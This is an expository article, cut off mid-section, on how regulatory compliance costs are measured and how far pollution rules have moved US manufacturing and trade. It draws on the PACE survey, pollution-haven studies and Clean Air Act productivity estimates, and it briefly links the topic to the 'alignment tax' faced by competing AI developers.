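# How large regulatory compliance costs are relative to firms' costs and profits, and how alignment taxes compare

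## How compliance costs are measured and when they could move a firm

Governments require firms to limit pollution, protect workers, pay minimum wages and keep records. A firm's compliance cost is what it spends to meet these requirements, plus the output or income it gives up to do so. In the United States, most efforts to measure this cost date from the 1970s, after the first wave of national environmental laws, and much of the interest came from a fear that factories would move to places with looser rules. For most industries, the measured cost was a few percent of production costs or less. That figure means little unless the reader knows what economists counted, what they divided it by, and how much it would have cost the firm to move.

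People who study competition between AI developers look to this evidence because they face a similar question, which is whether a developer that bears an "alignment tax" (the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one) would lose out to rivals that avoid it. Economists have decades of cases from older industries in which they know roughly what firms paid and what the firms did next.

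### What counts as a cost

A factory that must cut its smoke buys a filter, which is capital spending, and then pays every year for the power, parts and staff to run it, which is operating spending. The OECD's guidance for officials (2014) gives a more detailed breakdown, which includes the time staff spend working out what a new rule requires, the wages of those who carry it out, overheads, equipment, more expensive materials and outside consultants. The OECD counts the cost of supplying information to the state or third parties separately, as administrative burdens.

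Other costs are harder to find in a firm's accounts. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) lists legal costs, management attention that goes to the rule instead of the business, disrupted production, and investments that firms decide against. It also lists negative costs, or savings. A food processor spends less on its intake water when factories upstream pollute less, and a plant that redesigns a process to meet a standard sometimes makes it cheaper. These savings seldom cover the cost of the rule. In one study that Jaffe and colleagues review, two of five industries saved money this way, and neither saved enough to cover the direct cost.

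Most published figures cover only capital and operating spending, so they can miss large costs. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if a firm closes a plant rather than install expensive equipment, typical estimates record a cost of zero. Official assessments often exclude some costs by design. Australia's standard method, in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2024), leaves out opportunity costs (the value of what a firm could have done with the money) unless they come from a delay, although officials are supposed to analyse large ones separately.

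### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure compliance costs is to ask firms. The US Census Bureau did so for decades with its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey of factories, but researchers came to doubt the survey's accuracy, according to EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*. A manager can easily report the price of a scrubber added to a chimney. But when a new furnace both pollutes less and makes better steel, the manager has to guess how much of its price is due to the rule.

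An engineering estimate starts from the rule instead. The analyst lists the equipment and tasks that the rule requires, prices each one, and multiplies by the number of firms and by how often each must act. This works before a rule takes effect, when there is nobody to survey. According to the OECD, the number of affected firms is often a bigger source of error than the cost per firm. Prices can also change. A rule that requires double glazing may first raise the price of double-glazed windows, then lower it once factories mass-produce them. Jaffe and colleagues say that estimates made in advance may be too high because they largely assume existing technology.

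The remaining method compares regulated firms with unregulated or less regulated ones and looks for differences in output, productivity or employment. It can capture lost management time and idle production lines even if nobody recorded them, but it is easy to get wrong. The economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian reasoned that if a dollar spent on pollution control produced nothing saleable but did no other harm, a plant's output, for given inputs, should fall by one dollar. In 1993 they found a fall of three to four dollars, which implied that surveys were missing most of the cost. A year later they traced most of the excess to a statistical artefact. Value added (sales minus purchased materials and services) was the numerator of their productivity measure and the denominator of their measure of control spending, so any error in it pushed the two in opposite directions. With a method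 that avoids this problem, the fall was about $1.50 when they pooled all plants and years, and not clearly more than $1 when they allowed for fixed differences between plants. Even the $1.50 is doubtful, since a badly run plant may have both high control costs and low productivity without one causing the other.

If unregulated plants pick up the orders that regulated plants lose, the gap between the two groups also overstates the industry's total loss, which matters when judging the risk of relocation.

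### What the firm would have done anyway

Every method needs a baseline, an estimate of what firms would do without the rule. The Australian Office of Impact Analysis gives the example of a law requiring all airports to put up a perimeter fence, which may add no burden if airports normally build fences anyway. In an OECD example, a rule makes 1,000 firms report to an agency monthly instead of quarterly, at $200 a report. The firms will spend $2.4 million a year on reports, but they were already spending $800,000, so the rule costs $1.6 million.

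In practice, the baseline is hard to establish. Even with no pollution law, firms would control some pollution to avoid lawsuits, stay on good terms with neighbours and protect their image, but nobody observes how much. The OECD warns that estimates can be too low because the firms officials consult tend to be better run and already do much of what a rule would require. A regulator who wants the rule adopted has little reason to correct this bias. Estimates can also be too high, if managers count every piece of clean equipment as a compliance cost.

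Compliance costs also depend on timing. A rule that requires a particular machine costs little if the firm was about to replace its old one, and a lot if it has just done so. Several Australian states tightened their rules on tanning salons, which forced many owners to buy new sunbeds, and then banned the business. For those owners, nearly the whole price of the equipment was a cost of regulation. Because such cases differ so much, the OECD wants officials to report equipment costs both gross and net of what the firm would have spent anyway.

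### One cost, several percentages

A hypothetical firm has revenue of 100 a year, costs of 92 and profit of 8. It spends 60 of the 92 on materials and services from other firms, so its value added is 40. A new rule requires it to spend 1 a year on compliance.

| The cost of 1, divided by | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 1.0% |
| Total cost | 92 | 1.1% |
| Value added | 40 | 2.5% |
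| Profit | 8 | 12.5% |

These shares don't account for pass-through, the part of the cost a firm recovers by raising prices. The revenue share is roughly the percentage price increase that would cover the full cost. The profit share is the fraction of profit the owners lose if the firm can't raise prices at all, and it depends heavily on the profit margin. A cost equal to 1% of revenue takes half the profit of a firm with a 2% margin, but only about 3% of the profit of a firm with a 30% margin.

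One-off costs have to become yearly ones before they fit in the table. The British government's formula, which the OECD reproduces, divides the one-off cost by an annuity factor:

a = ((1 + r) / r) × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t)

Here r is the discount rate, which reflects the firm's cost of tying up money, and t is the number of years over which the cost is spread. At 7% over ten years, the factor is about 7.5, so buying a machine that costs 7.5 and lasts ten years is equivalent to spending 1 a year over that period.

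### When a saving pays for a move

A firm gains by moving only if the yearly saving S exceeds M/a + D, where M is the one-off cost of moving, a is the annuity factor that converts it to a yearly cost, and D is any yearly disadvantage of the new site in wages, inputs, transport or access to customers.

Suppose our firm could escape its entire compliance cost by moving, so that S is 1. The move would cost 40, which covers a new plant, severance pay and lost production, minus what the old site sells for. Spread over twenty years at 7%, which gives an annuity factor of 11.3, the firm would pay about 3.5 a year to save 1. Even if the new site were just as good in every other respect, the move would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 11.3, or about six weeks' revenue. If freight from the new site added 1 a year, it would cancel the saving, and the firm would have no reason to move even if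 somebody else paid for the whole move.

A firm that moves also usually saves less than its compliance cost, because the destination has its own rules. Jaffe and colleagues noted in 1995 that other Western industrial democracies were not much laxer than the United States on air and water pollution, and that multinationals were reluctant to build substandard plants in countries with much laxer rules.

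Still, a saving of 1 can be enough to change where a firm produces. A firm that needs a new plant anyway has to pay for construction wherever it builds, so M hardly affects the comparison. A firm with plants in two countries can shift orders between them without building. Moving also costs less in footloose industries, which have little fixed capital and no need to be near particular suppliers or customers. If moving costs 5 instead of 40, it comes to 0.44 a year, which is less than the saving of 1.

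A small compliance cost can also move a firm that is already close to leaving for other reasons. Suppose lower wages abroad are worth 3 a year to our original firm, so that D equals −3. The firm stays if moving costs 3.5 a year, but it leaves once a new rule costs it 1 a year at home and nothing abroad. The number of firms that a small cost causes to move therefore depends on how many were already that close to leaving, which can't be inferred from an industry's average compliance cost. Martin, Muuls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry compensation under relocation risk*, apply similar reasoning to firms that governments pay to stay. They argue that under an efficient scheme, the last euro paid to each firm reduces the expected damage from relocation by the same amount. A firm with high costs but no real prospect of leaving would therefore get little.

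Californian furniture makers seem to have met the condition. A US government survey cited by Jaffe and colleagues suggested that some moved their factories to Mexico after California tightened its air standards for paints and solvents. In 1991 the American furniture industry spent only 0.34% of its sales on running its pollution controls. The Californian firms presumably faced higher costs relative to sales, and lower wages in Mexico must also have encouraged the move.

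### Who else bears the cost

A firm that stays can try to recover the cost by raising its price, which works better if its rivals bear the same cost. In that case, each can charge more without losing customers to the others, and the only limit is that some buyers will purchase less. A firm that bears the cost alone also loses customers to its rivals when it raises its price. In the textbook case of perfect competition, where many small firms sell an identical product, such a firm cannot raise its price at all.

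RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the British Office of Fair Trading, gives formulas for the cases in between. They apply to n similar firms that sell the same product, choose how much to make and let the market set the price. The formulas assume that each extra unit costs the same to produce and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. When a cost hits every firm, the price rises by n/(n + 1) of that cost. When it hits only one firm, the price rises by 1/(n + 1) of it.

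With four firms, the shares are 80% and 20%. Suppose our firm has a compliance cost of 1 that varies with its output. If all four firms bear the cost, ours recovers 0.8 through the higher price and loses 0.2, or 2.5% of its profit. If ours bears it alone, it recovers 0.2 and loses 0.8, or 10% of its profit, while its three rivals get the higher price without bearing the cost. Our firm also loses sales in both cases, and the loss is worse when it bears the cost alone. With twenty firms, the gap widens to 95% versus 5%.

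These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and vary considerably with the choice of demand curve. RBB Economics found some empirical support for the idea that firms pass on more of the costs they share with competitors than of the costs they bear alone, but no clear evidence on how large the difference is. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used the American fracking boom to separate the effects of an oil refiner's own costs and its competitors' costs on its prices. The formulas also cover only costs that grow with each unit sold. A legal department costs the same however much the firm sells, so in the simplest models it gives the firm no reason to raise prices, at least until some competitors leave the market.

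Whether rivals share a cost often depends on what the rule applies to. An exhaust standard for every car sold in a country applies to importers and domestic makers alike, so a carmaker can't avoid the cost by moving its factory and can expect to recover much of it from buyers. A limit on smoke from car factories applies only to plants inside the country. Foreign rivals don't pay that cost, so their competition holds prices down, and a domestic firm can avoid the cost by moving production abroad.

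## Pollution control in US factories and its effect on trade

Most of what economists know about the cost of pollution rules to American factories comes from the PACE survey. The Census Bureau sent it out every year from 1973 to 1994, except 1987, then dropped it to save money. The EPA later paid for surveys of spending in 1999 and 2005. Environmental agencies in other rich countries seldom tracked such costs, as Jaffe and colleagues noted in 1995, so much of the early research on whether strict rules drive industry abroad used American data.

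Economists call it a pollution haven effect when production or trade shifts toward places because their environmental rules are weaker. Most early studies did not find this effect, and the low costs in the PACE survey seemed to explain why. Later studies did find it, and in one of them the researchers argued that relocation itself had distorted the cost figures.

### What the survey counts

Becker and Shadbegian (2004), in *A Change of PACE*, describe the form that factories filled in until 1994. Managers reported a year's operating costs and capital spending on pollution abatement, which included prevention, recycling, disposal, monitoring and the related paperwork. They divided the operating costs between air, water and solid waste, and also by type: depreciation of equipment, wages, fuel and electricity, contractors, and materials and other items. They separately reported payments to governments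 for sewage and waste collection.

The operating cost figure includes depreciation, so it already covers part of the price of equipment bought in earlier years, but it does not include the cost of the capital tied up in that equipment.

The survey also left out many businesses. Before 1999 it excluded plants with fewer than 20 employees, which accounted for only about 2% of spending in the early surveys, and clothing factories, which mostly rented their premises and left waste to the landlord. It never covered farms, building firms, hauliers, dry cleaners or landfills. From 1988 to 1994, power companies and mines received a different form that covered only capital spending, so the PACE figures leave out what power stations spent on running their pollution controls.

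A factory's reported spending on pollution control depended heavily on how its manager interpreted the survey question. For 2005, the U.S. Census Bureau (2006) told managers to include only spending whose primary purpose was environmental protection. A furnace bought mainly to make better steel would therefore not count, even if it prevented a lot of smoke.

The survey results were sensitive to changes in the questionnaire. The 1999 survey counted only pollution treatment as abatement and dropped depreciation from operating costs. After adjusting for these changes as well as they could, Becker and Shadbegian found that manufacturers' environmental spending had fallen by 27% since 1994, and by 60% in the petroleum industry. They doubted that the whole decline was real, and suspected that vague instructions and light checking of the answers had made the 1999 figures too low. Two official surveys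 also gave very different figures for 1994. A survey of oil companies put their capital spending on pollution control at $4.7 billion, while the PACE survey of individual plants put it at $2.6 billion. Part of the gap may come from the companies' other businesses, which the plant survey would have assigned to other industries.

### What factories paid

Jaffe and colleagues took their main figures from the 1991 survey. The 2005 survey went back to roughly the pre-1999 definitions, so the two are broadly comparable. The 2005 shares below come from dividing the U.S. Census Bureau's published totals.

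| Industry | Operating cost as share of shipments, 1991 | Same, 2005 | Share of new capital spending, 1991 | Same, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 0.62% | 0.44% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Petroleum and coal products | 1.80% | 0.79% | 24.8% | 15.8% |
| Primary metals | 1.51% | 1.14% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chemicals | 1.38% | 0.86% | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Paper | 1.27% | 1.10% | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Fabricated metal products | 0.54% | 0.26% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
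| Furniture | 0.34% | 0.16% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Small differences between the years mean little, because by 2005 the government had redrawn its industry categories and added employee benefits to labor costs on the form. The ratio for petroleum fell sharply partly because the value of refiners' shipments nearly tripled as oil became more expensive. Refiners reported more spending in 2005 than in 1991, at least before adjusting for inflation.

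The capital shares are much higher than the operating shares, but they are shares of investment, which is small compared with sales. In 1991 refiners put a quarter of their new investment into pollution control, about $1.5 billion, or 0.9% of the industry's shipments. Annual operating and capital spending on pollution control together came to about 0.9% of shipments for all manufacturing and 2.7% for petroleum, though these totals count some equipment twice.

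Pollution control also costs some narrow sectors much more than the figures for broad industry groups suggest. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) reports that operating costs for pollution control averaged 1.22% of value added across about 130 sectors between 1977 and 1986. They ranged from 0.025% for magazine publishers to 11.8% for smelters and refiners of metals such as copper and aluminum. In 2005, the ten industries with the highest abatement costs spent an average of roughly 3% of the value of their shipments on abatement, compared with 16% on labor and 9% on energy, according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*.

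The U.S. Census Bureau last ran the PACE survey for 2005 and describes it as the only source of industry data on pollution abatement. Any cost share for American manufacturing taken from the survey is therefore based on data more than twenty years old.

Jaffe and colleagues also cite a higher figure from EPA, which put the cost of federal environmental rules at about 2% of total production costs for US industry as a whole. The 0.62% covers only factories. Jaffe and colleagues list electric utilities, which the PACE operating figures omit, among the industries that paid more than 2%. The treatment of equipment probably also contributes to the gap, because PACE operating costs include depreciation but no return on capital, whereas EPA's national cost estimates from the period charged 7% a year for the money tied up in equipment. Measuring costs against production costs rather than sales explains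 less of the gap, since production costs make up most of a typical firm's sales.

### From small costs to weak relocation

If complying with environmental rules makes up 2% of a firm's production costs, the firm can save at most 2% by avoiding them. Wages, energy prices, raw materials and infrastructure often differ between countries by much more. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that these differences would outweigh the effect of environmental rules in most industries, and that economists shouldn't expect the rules to have much influence on where firms produce.

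Jaffe and colleagues gave four other reasons why studies had found so little effect. First, other rich countries had similar rules, so a firm that moved to one would save less than its full compliance cost. According to the OECD, the United States spent 1.4% of its GDP on pollution control in 1990, compared with 1.6% in West Germany, 1.5% in Britain and 1.0% in France. Second, multinationals were reluctant to build substandard plants, which also reduced what they could save by moving. Jaffe and colleagues thought that any remaining willingness to build dirty plants abroad had ended with the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Third, local firms in developing countries often installed more pollution control than the law there required. Fourth, researchers had no good measure of how strict each country's rules were, so they could have missed an effect that existed.

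Jaffe and colleagues found more than a hundred studies with some bearing on competitiveness. Hardly any two addressed the same question, and their findings varied. Patrick Low and Alexander Yeats studied world trade in the products of pollution-intensive industries between 1965 and 1988. North America's share of these exports fell from 21% to 14%, while Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4% to 8.4%. Dirty industries leaving rich countries could explain this shift, but so could Asian countries industrializing and building steelworks to supply their own builders and carmakers. Rich countries still produced most of these exports in 1988.

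Most studies within the United States found that state environmental rules had little or no effect on where firms built new plants, even though a new plant involves no moving costs. In a 1992 study, however, Arik Levinson found that differences between states' rules had some effect on where large companies in pollution-intensive industries located their branch plants.

Joseph Kalt studied American trade between 1967 and 1977. Across 78 industries, he found no clear link between rising compliance costs and falling net exports (exports minus imports). He did find a link among manufacturers alone, and it became stronger when he removed the chemical industry. That was troubling because chemical makers had some of the highest compliance costs. They had also exported very successfully during those years, presumably for reasons unrelated to pollution rules.

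Jaffe and colleagues warned that the spending data were notoriously unreliable, even in the United States, and that this alone might explain why they had found so little effect. Only two of the studies they reviewed accounted for the delays and lawsuits that come with American regulation, which might deter firms more than the price of equipment does. Enforcement was also hard to measure. They expected the data to get worse because firms were switching from filters and scrubbers to redesigned processes, and nobody could separate out how much of a new process's cost was environmental. They said economists might know less about total costs in ten years than they did in 1995.

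### Imports from Mexico

The North American Free Trade Agreement made this debate political. In 1993, its opponents argued that American companies would move to Mexico to take advantage of weaker environmental standards. Mexico was also a good place to look for such an effect. It bordered the United States, traded heavily with it and had much looser rules, so if lower pollution control costs attracted factories anywhere, they should have done so there.

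The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger tested this with data for 1987. According to Jaffe and colleagues, the two economists examined which features of American industries predicted high values on three measures: total imports from Mexico, imports of goods that American firms had sent abroad for assembly, and activity in the maquiladoras, the factories near the border that could import parts duty-free if they exported most of their output. Labor intensity had a large effect on all three measures. Pollution control costs, as a share of value added, had a small effect that they could not distinguish from zero.

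This became one of the best-known results in the field, and it is consistent with pollution control costs being small. If an industry spends 1% of its value added on pollution control and far more on wages, a country with cheap labor will attract labor-intensive industries, whether they are clean or dirty. But the study compared different industries at a single point in time. Levinson and Taylor point out that in some of Grossman and Krueger's regressions, industries with higher abatement costs had significantly lower imports. Small costs might explain why the effect on imports was close to zero, but not why it was the opposite of what was expected.

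### How relocation can hide its own effect

Levinson and Taylor think that the cost data themselves are misleading. Their explanation starts from the way the PACE survey works. It covers only factories in the United States, and researchers use its results by sector, as a ratio:

θ = pollution control spending of a sector's US plants / value added of those plants

A sector's θ can fall when rules tighten, because its dirtier industries may close. Suppose two products each account for half of a sector's value added. Makers of the clean product spend 1% of their value added on pollution control, and makers of the dirty one spend 5%, so θ is 3%. Stricter rules then raise the cost to 1.5% for the clean product and would raise it to 8% for the dirty one. All the makers of the dirty product close, and customers import it instead. The survey now covers only the clean plants, so θ falls to 1.5%. If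 the dirty plants had stayed open, it would have risen to 4.75%. A researcher who used θ to measure strictness would wrongly conclude that imports rose even though the rules had loosened.

This example is extreme, but a milder version causes the same problem. Tighter rules raise θ in the plants that stay, but they also remove the dirtiest plants, which lowers θ, so the measured increase is too small. Levinson and Taylor found signs of such a shift in the American data. When they recalculated abatement costs for 1974 to 1994 holding each broad industry group at its 1974 share of manufacturing, the costs were higher than the published ones, and higher still when they used narrower sectors. American manufacturing had therefore shifted toward cleaner products, though they don't claim that pollution rules caused the whole shift.

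Even if American rules stay the same, foreign conditions can make a comparison of sectors wrongly suggest that high pollution costs keep imports out. If two American sectors have identical products, pollution and rules, but foreign producers have lower labor costs in one of them, more of that sector's output will move abroad. The dirtiest production will move first, because looser foreign rules add to foreign producers' advantage there. That sector ends up with high imports and a low θ, while the other has low imports and a high θ.

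Foreign pollution rules have a similar effect. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production becomes profitable in the United States again. American imports fall and θ rises, even though no American rule has changed. Researchers rarely have data on foreign rules, so they can't easily correct for this.

All three mechanisms hide a pollution haven effect only if dirty industries are the ones that move. Levinson and Taylor acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere, because some very dirty industries depend on local natural resources and can't leave, while relatively clean assembly work moves easily. In a sector that loses its clean plants first, θ would rise too much instead of too little.

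### Estimates for Mexico and Canada

To see how much this matters, Levinson and Taylor used data on US trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986. Over that period, abatement costs roughly doubled as a share of value added in the average sector. The data stop at 1986 because the government changed its industry codes the following year.

The twenty sectors with the highest abatement costs spent 4.8% of their value added on pollution control, and the twenty with the lowest spent 0.12%. Surprisingly, a simple comparison shows that the United States imported relatively more of the high-cost, dirty sectors' goods from Canada, which had strict pollution rules, and relatively more of the low-cost, clean sectors' goods from Mexico, which had loose ones. This is probably because Canada has forests and minerals, which supply dirty industries such as pulp mills, while Mexico has cheap labor, which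 attracts cleaner industries.

These advantages change slowly, so Levinson and Taylor next compared each sector with itself over time:

N = aθ + bT + sector effect + year effect + error

N is net imports (imports minus exports) divided by the sector's US shipments, and T is the tariff. The sector effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a sector, such as its dependence on timber, and the year effect accounts for whatever changes for all sectors at once. The coefficient a shows whether net imports grew faster in sectors where abatement costs grew faster. When θ rose by one percentage point, net imports from Mexico rose by 0.064% of the sector's US shipments, and net imports from Canada rose by 0.53%.

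This deals with fixed differences between sectors, but not with plants that disappear from the survey or with changes in foreign rules. Levinson and Taylor therefore needed an instrument, which here means a source of change in American abatement costs that is unrelated to a sector's own trade. They found candidates because states set much of American environmental policy and different sectors cluster in different states.

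If paint makers are concentrated in a state where other industries start to pollute more, the state may tighten its rules, raising paint makers' costs for reasons unrelated to the paint trade. For each sector, Levinson and Taylor estimated how much of each of 14 pollutants all the other sectors emitted in each state. They then averaged these estimates across states, weighting each state by its share of the sector's value added in 1977. They averaged income per person in the same way, because richer residents tend to demand a cleaner environment. Since the weights stayed at their 1977 values, a sector's later moves between states could not directly affect the averages. They used the averages to predict each sector's abatement costs, and related trade to the predicted costs instead of the reported ones.

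With this method, the coefficient more than doubled for Mexico, to 0.144, and rose by half for Canada, to 0.79. θ rose by 0.64 percentage points in the average sector over the period, which by these estimates added $14 million to yearly net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada. These amounts are about a tenth of the growth in total two-way trade over the same years, which was $154 million with Mexico and $601 million with Canada. For the twenty sectors whose costs rose most, the same coefficients imply extra net imports of $82 million from Mexico and $453 million from Canada, more than half of the growth in trade in each case. Levinson and Taylor warn that coefficients estimated for average sectors may not apply to such extreme ones.

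The instruments are valid only if no single sector is big enough to influence its state's environmental policy or average income, which is doubtful in cases such as oil refining in Louisiana. When Levinson and Taylor dropped the cases where a sector made up more than 3% of a state's economy, their estimates rose. More worryingly, many of the instruments predicted abatement costs in the opposite direction to the one the argument implies. For example, costs grew more slowly in sectors located in states with fast-growing incomes, perhaps because national rules were forcing lax states to catch up. Many of the pollution measures also move together, so their separate effects are hard to interpret. Finally, the instruments failed a standard statistical test of whether they are unrelated to the part of trade that the model leaves unexplained.

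The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. In Levinson and Taylor's alternative versions, the coefficient ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada. But each was higher than the estimate without instruments, and even that estimate contradicts the view that pollution costs had no effect on trade.

Levinson and Taylor call the effect economically significant, and it was, relative to trade with Mexico and Canada. But the extra net imports from the two countries over nine years came to $93 million for the average sector, or 0.6% of the $15.6 billion of goods it shipped a year. Jaffe and colleagues had argued that the effect was small, and relative to shipments it was, at least in the average sector and for these two countries.

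### Which industries move

Averages can hide strong effects in a few places. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), looked for such effects in 382 narrowly defined American industries between 1978 and 1992. They measured pollution control costs as a share of spending on materials, which averaged about 1%, and compared each industry with itself over time. For all industries and trading partners together, a 20% increase in an industry's environmental costs went with an increase of less than 1% in its net imports, which they could not distinguish from zero. They then tested three possible explanations for this result.

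**Most trade is between countries with similar rules.** If France tightens its standards when the United States does, a factory gains nothing by moving there, and including trade with France makes any effect on trade with poorer countries harder to detect. Ederington and colleagues split the trading partners into members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, and everyone else. American environmental costs had no clear effect on trade with OECD countries, but higher costs went with significantly higher net imports from the rest. A 20% increase in costs raised those net imports by about 4%. When they instead divided countries by an index of environmental strictness, the pattern was similar, but the effect for countries with lax rules was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

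This result is hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's, which showed a larger effect for Canada, an OECD member, than for Mexico. The two studies used different industry definitions and methods, and Ederington and colleagues did not use instrumental variables. Canada may also differ from the OECD average because it is next door and makes many of the pollution-intensive goods the United States buys. Either way, the Canadian estimate suggests that a country can gain business when its neighbor's costs rise, even if its own rules aren't loose.

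**Some industries can't easily move.** Ederington and colleagues measured mobility in three ways. The first was shipping cost, which is high for cement and low for jewelry and computers. The second was the value of an industry's buildings relative to its sales, which is high for pulp mills and glassworks and low for book publishers and bicycle makers. The third was how tightly an industry clusters in one area, as carpet mills do, on the theory that a firm that leaves a cluster loses nearby suppliers and skilled workers.

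The effect of environmental costs was significantly weaker in industries with expensive buildings and in those with high shipping costs. Clustering made no clear difference. With all three measures included together, only the cost of buildings remained significant, which fits the idea that firms weigh a yearly saving against the one-off cost of a new plant.

An increase in environmental costs equal to 1% of materials costs raised net imports by 0.96% of shipments in an industry in the middle of the range on all three measures. The increase was 0.2% in one of the least mobile industries and 1.5% in one of the most mobile. (The paper's text calls these changes decreases, but its regression results imply increases.) According to the World Resources Institute, materials cost American manufacturers about half the value of their shipments, so 1% of materials costs is about 0.5% of sales. In the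 most mobile industries, net imports therefore rose by roughly three times the increase in environmental costs.

Ederington and colleagues found weak evidence against the explanation that Jaffe and colleagues had favored, that environmental costs are too small to matter in most industries. They reasoned that if it were right, an extra point of cost should have more effect in industries where these costs were already high, but the effect seemed smaller in those dirtier industries. The difference largely disappeared once they accounted for how easily industries can move. Dirty industries respond less because they tend to be hard to move. Cement works, paper mills and smelters pollute a lot, and they also need large plants or have to be near their customers or raw materials.

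Ederington and colleagues took this as evidence against the small-cost explanation, but it counts against only one version of it, in which costs have no effect until they pass some threshold. The test compares the effect of one extra point of cost in different industries, so the result is still consistent with a simpler version, in which each point moves a little trade and most industries face so few points that the total is small.

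Earlier researchers looked for pollution havens in the industries with the highest pollution control costs, because those had the most to gain from leaving. But most of those industries couldn't move, so their response to small costs is weak evidence of how a business with cheap premises and an easily shipped product would respond to the same costs.

### More recent assessments

Governments have revived interest in the question by citing the risk of relocation to justify charges on the carbon content of imports. The economists Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor recently reviewed the evidence and, according to ProMarket's *Pollution Havens* page, found the results mixed, often small, and very sensitive to how researchers measure regulation, model trade and allow for the mobility of industries. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026)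 adds that governments often tighten rules because pollution has risen or the mix of industries has changed. Strict rules can therefore be a result of where industry has gone as well as a cause. Where a pollution haven effect exists, it tends to be limited to particular sectors and rarely shows up in a country's total trade.

An OECD working paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, found a similar pattern. A country's stricter environmental policies had no significant effect on its overall trade in manufactured goods. They were associated with a disadvantage in dirty industries and a corresponding advantage in cleaner ones, and both effects were notably smaller than those of removing trade barriers.

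## Clean Air Act counties and the costs that surveys miss

The PACE survey misses costs that managers can't easily report, such as lost output or an abandoned expansion. To estimate these costs, economists compare plants under strict rules with similar plants under looser ones. They can do this within the US because the Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules in counties with dirtier air.

### How the law sorts counties

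After Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, the EPA set national limits for four air pollutants: carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide, ozone and airborne particles. Every year since 1978, it has classified each county as in "attainment" for a pollutant if the county's air meets the limit, or "nonattainment" if it doesn't. States must clean up their nonattainment counties or risk losing federal money.

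Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, explain what the rating means for a polluting plant. A new plant in a nonattainment county must install the cleanest equipment available, whatever it costs, and may also have to pay another polluter in the county to cut emissions. Existing plants usually need only simple retrofits, but they lose this treatment if they expand or replace their equipment. In attainment counties, large new plants must install control equipment but can negotiate with the regulator over the cost. Existing plants and small new ones face no specific equipment rules.

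The law doesn't assign the strict rules to plants at random, as an ideal experiment would, but it allows three useful comparisons. Economists can compare a plant with itself before and after its county's rating changes. They can also compare it with plants in the same industry in cleaner counties, which face the same oil prices and foreign competitors, and with non-polluting plants in the same county, which the rules don't cover. Greenstone (2001), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, gives the example of the county around Pittsburgh, which was in nonattainment for several pollutants during the recession of 1980–82. Polluting plants there cut back, but so did clean ones, and a researcher who ignored the clean ones would attribute the effects of the recession to the rules.

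The ratings also depend partly on chance. Nearly the whole Northeast was in nonattainment for ozone at one time or another, partly because wind carried pollution there from the Ohio Valley.

These comparisons measure only the extra cost of being in a nonattainment county. Attainment counties have some rules too, so the full cost of the law is probably higher.

### The loss of productivity

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used the county ratings to estimate what the rules cost factories. They had nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of about 189,000 plants between 1972 and 1993. Their measure was total factor productivity (TFP), the output a plant gets from a given quantity of inputs. In simplified form, they assume that a plant's output is

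Q = A × (λ_L × L)^α × (λ_K × K)^(1 − α)

Here L and K are the labor and capital the plant pays for, A is its level of technology, and α is the weight of labor in production. The two λ terms are the fractions of labor and capital that actually help to make the product. A scrubber counts as capital and a compliance officer counts as labor, but neither produces anything the plant can sell, so each lowers a λ. Dividing output by the inputs the plant pays for gives its measured productivity:

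TFP = A × λ_L^α × λ_K^(1 − α)

If a rule ties up 5% of a plant's labor and 5% of its capital, both λs fall from 1 to 0.95 and productivity falls by 5%. Researchers can estimate this loss without asking managers which spending was environmental.

Among plants that stayed open, those in polluting industries were 2.6% less productive when their county exceeded the limit for a pollutant they emitted (standard error 0.6 points). Other versions of the calculation gave losses between 1.6% and 4.4%. The effects seemed to last, since a nonattainment rating still lowered productivity two years later.

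Industries differed widely from this average. Makers of organic chemicals produced about an eighth of the regulated output but accounted for most of the loss. Their productivity fell by about 17%, equivalent to $9.2 billion of output a year in 2010 dollars. Productivity fell by 6.3% among smelters and refiners of metals other than iron, and by 2.4% among makers of rubber and plastics. Oil refining, steel, and the group that includes glass and concrete showed no clear effect, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%.

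### Corrections for prices and closures

Greenstone and colleagues thought the 2.6% estimate was too low, partly because the data record a plant's revenue instead of its physical output. If a plant makes 4% less but raises its price by 1%, its revenue falls by only about 3%, which understates the loss in output.

Greenstone and colleagues could check this for ready-mixed concrete because the Census Bureau collects both quantities and revenue for it. Concrete plants in nonattainment counties charged 2.7% more and produced 3.3% less from the same inputs, although the second figure was too imprecise to rule out zero. Measured by revenue, their productivity was only 0.6% lower. For manufacturing as a whole, they compared price and productivity changes in 459 industries. When productivity fell by 1%, prices rose by about 0.35%, so a 1% loss would show up as only a 0.65% loss when measured by revenue.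 Dividing the 2.6% loss measured by revenue by 0.65 gives a true loss of 4.0%.

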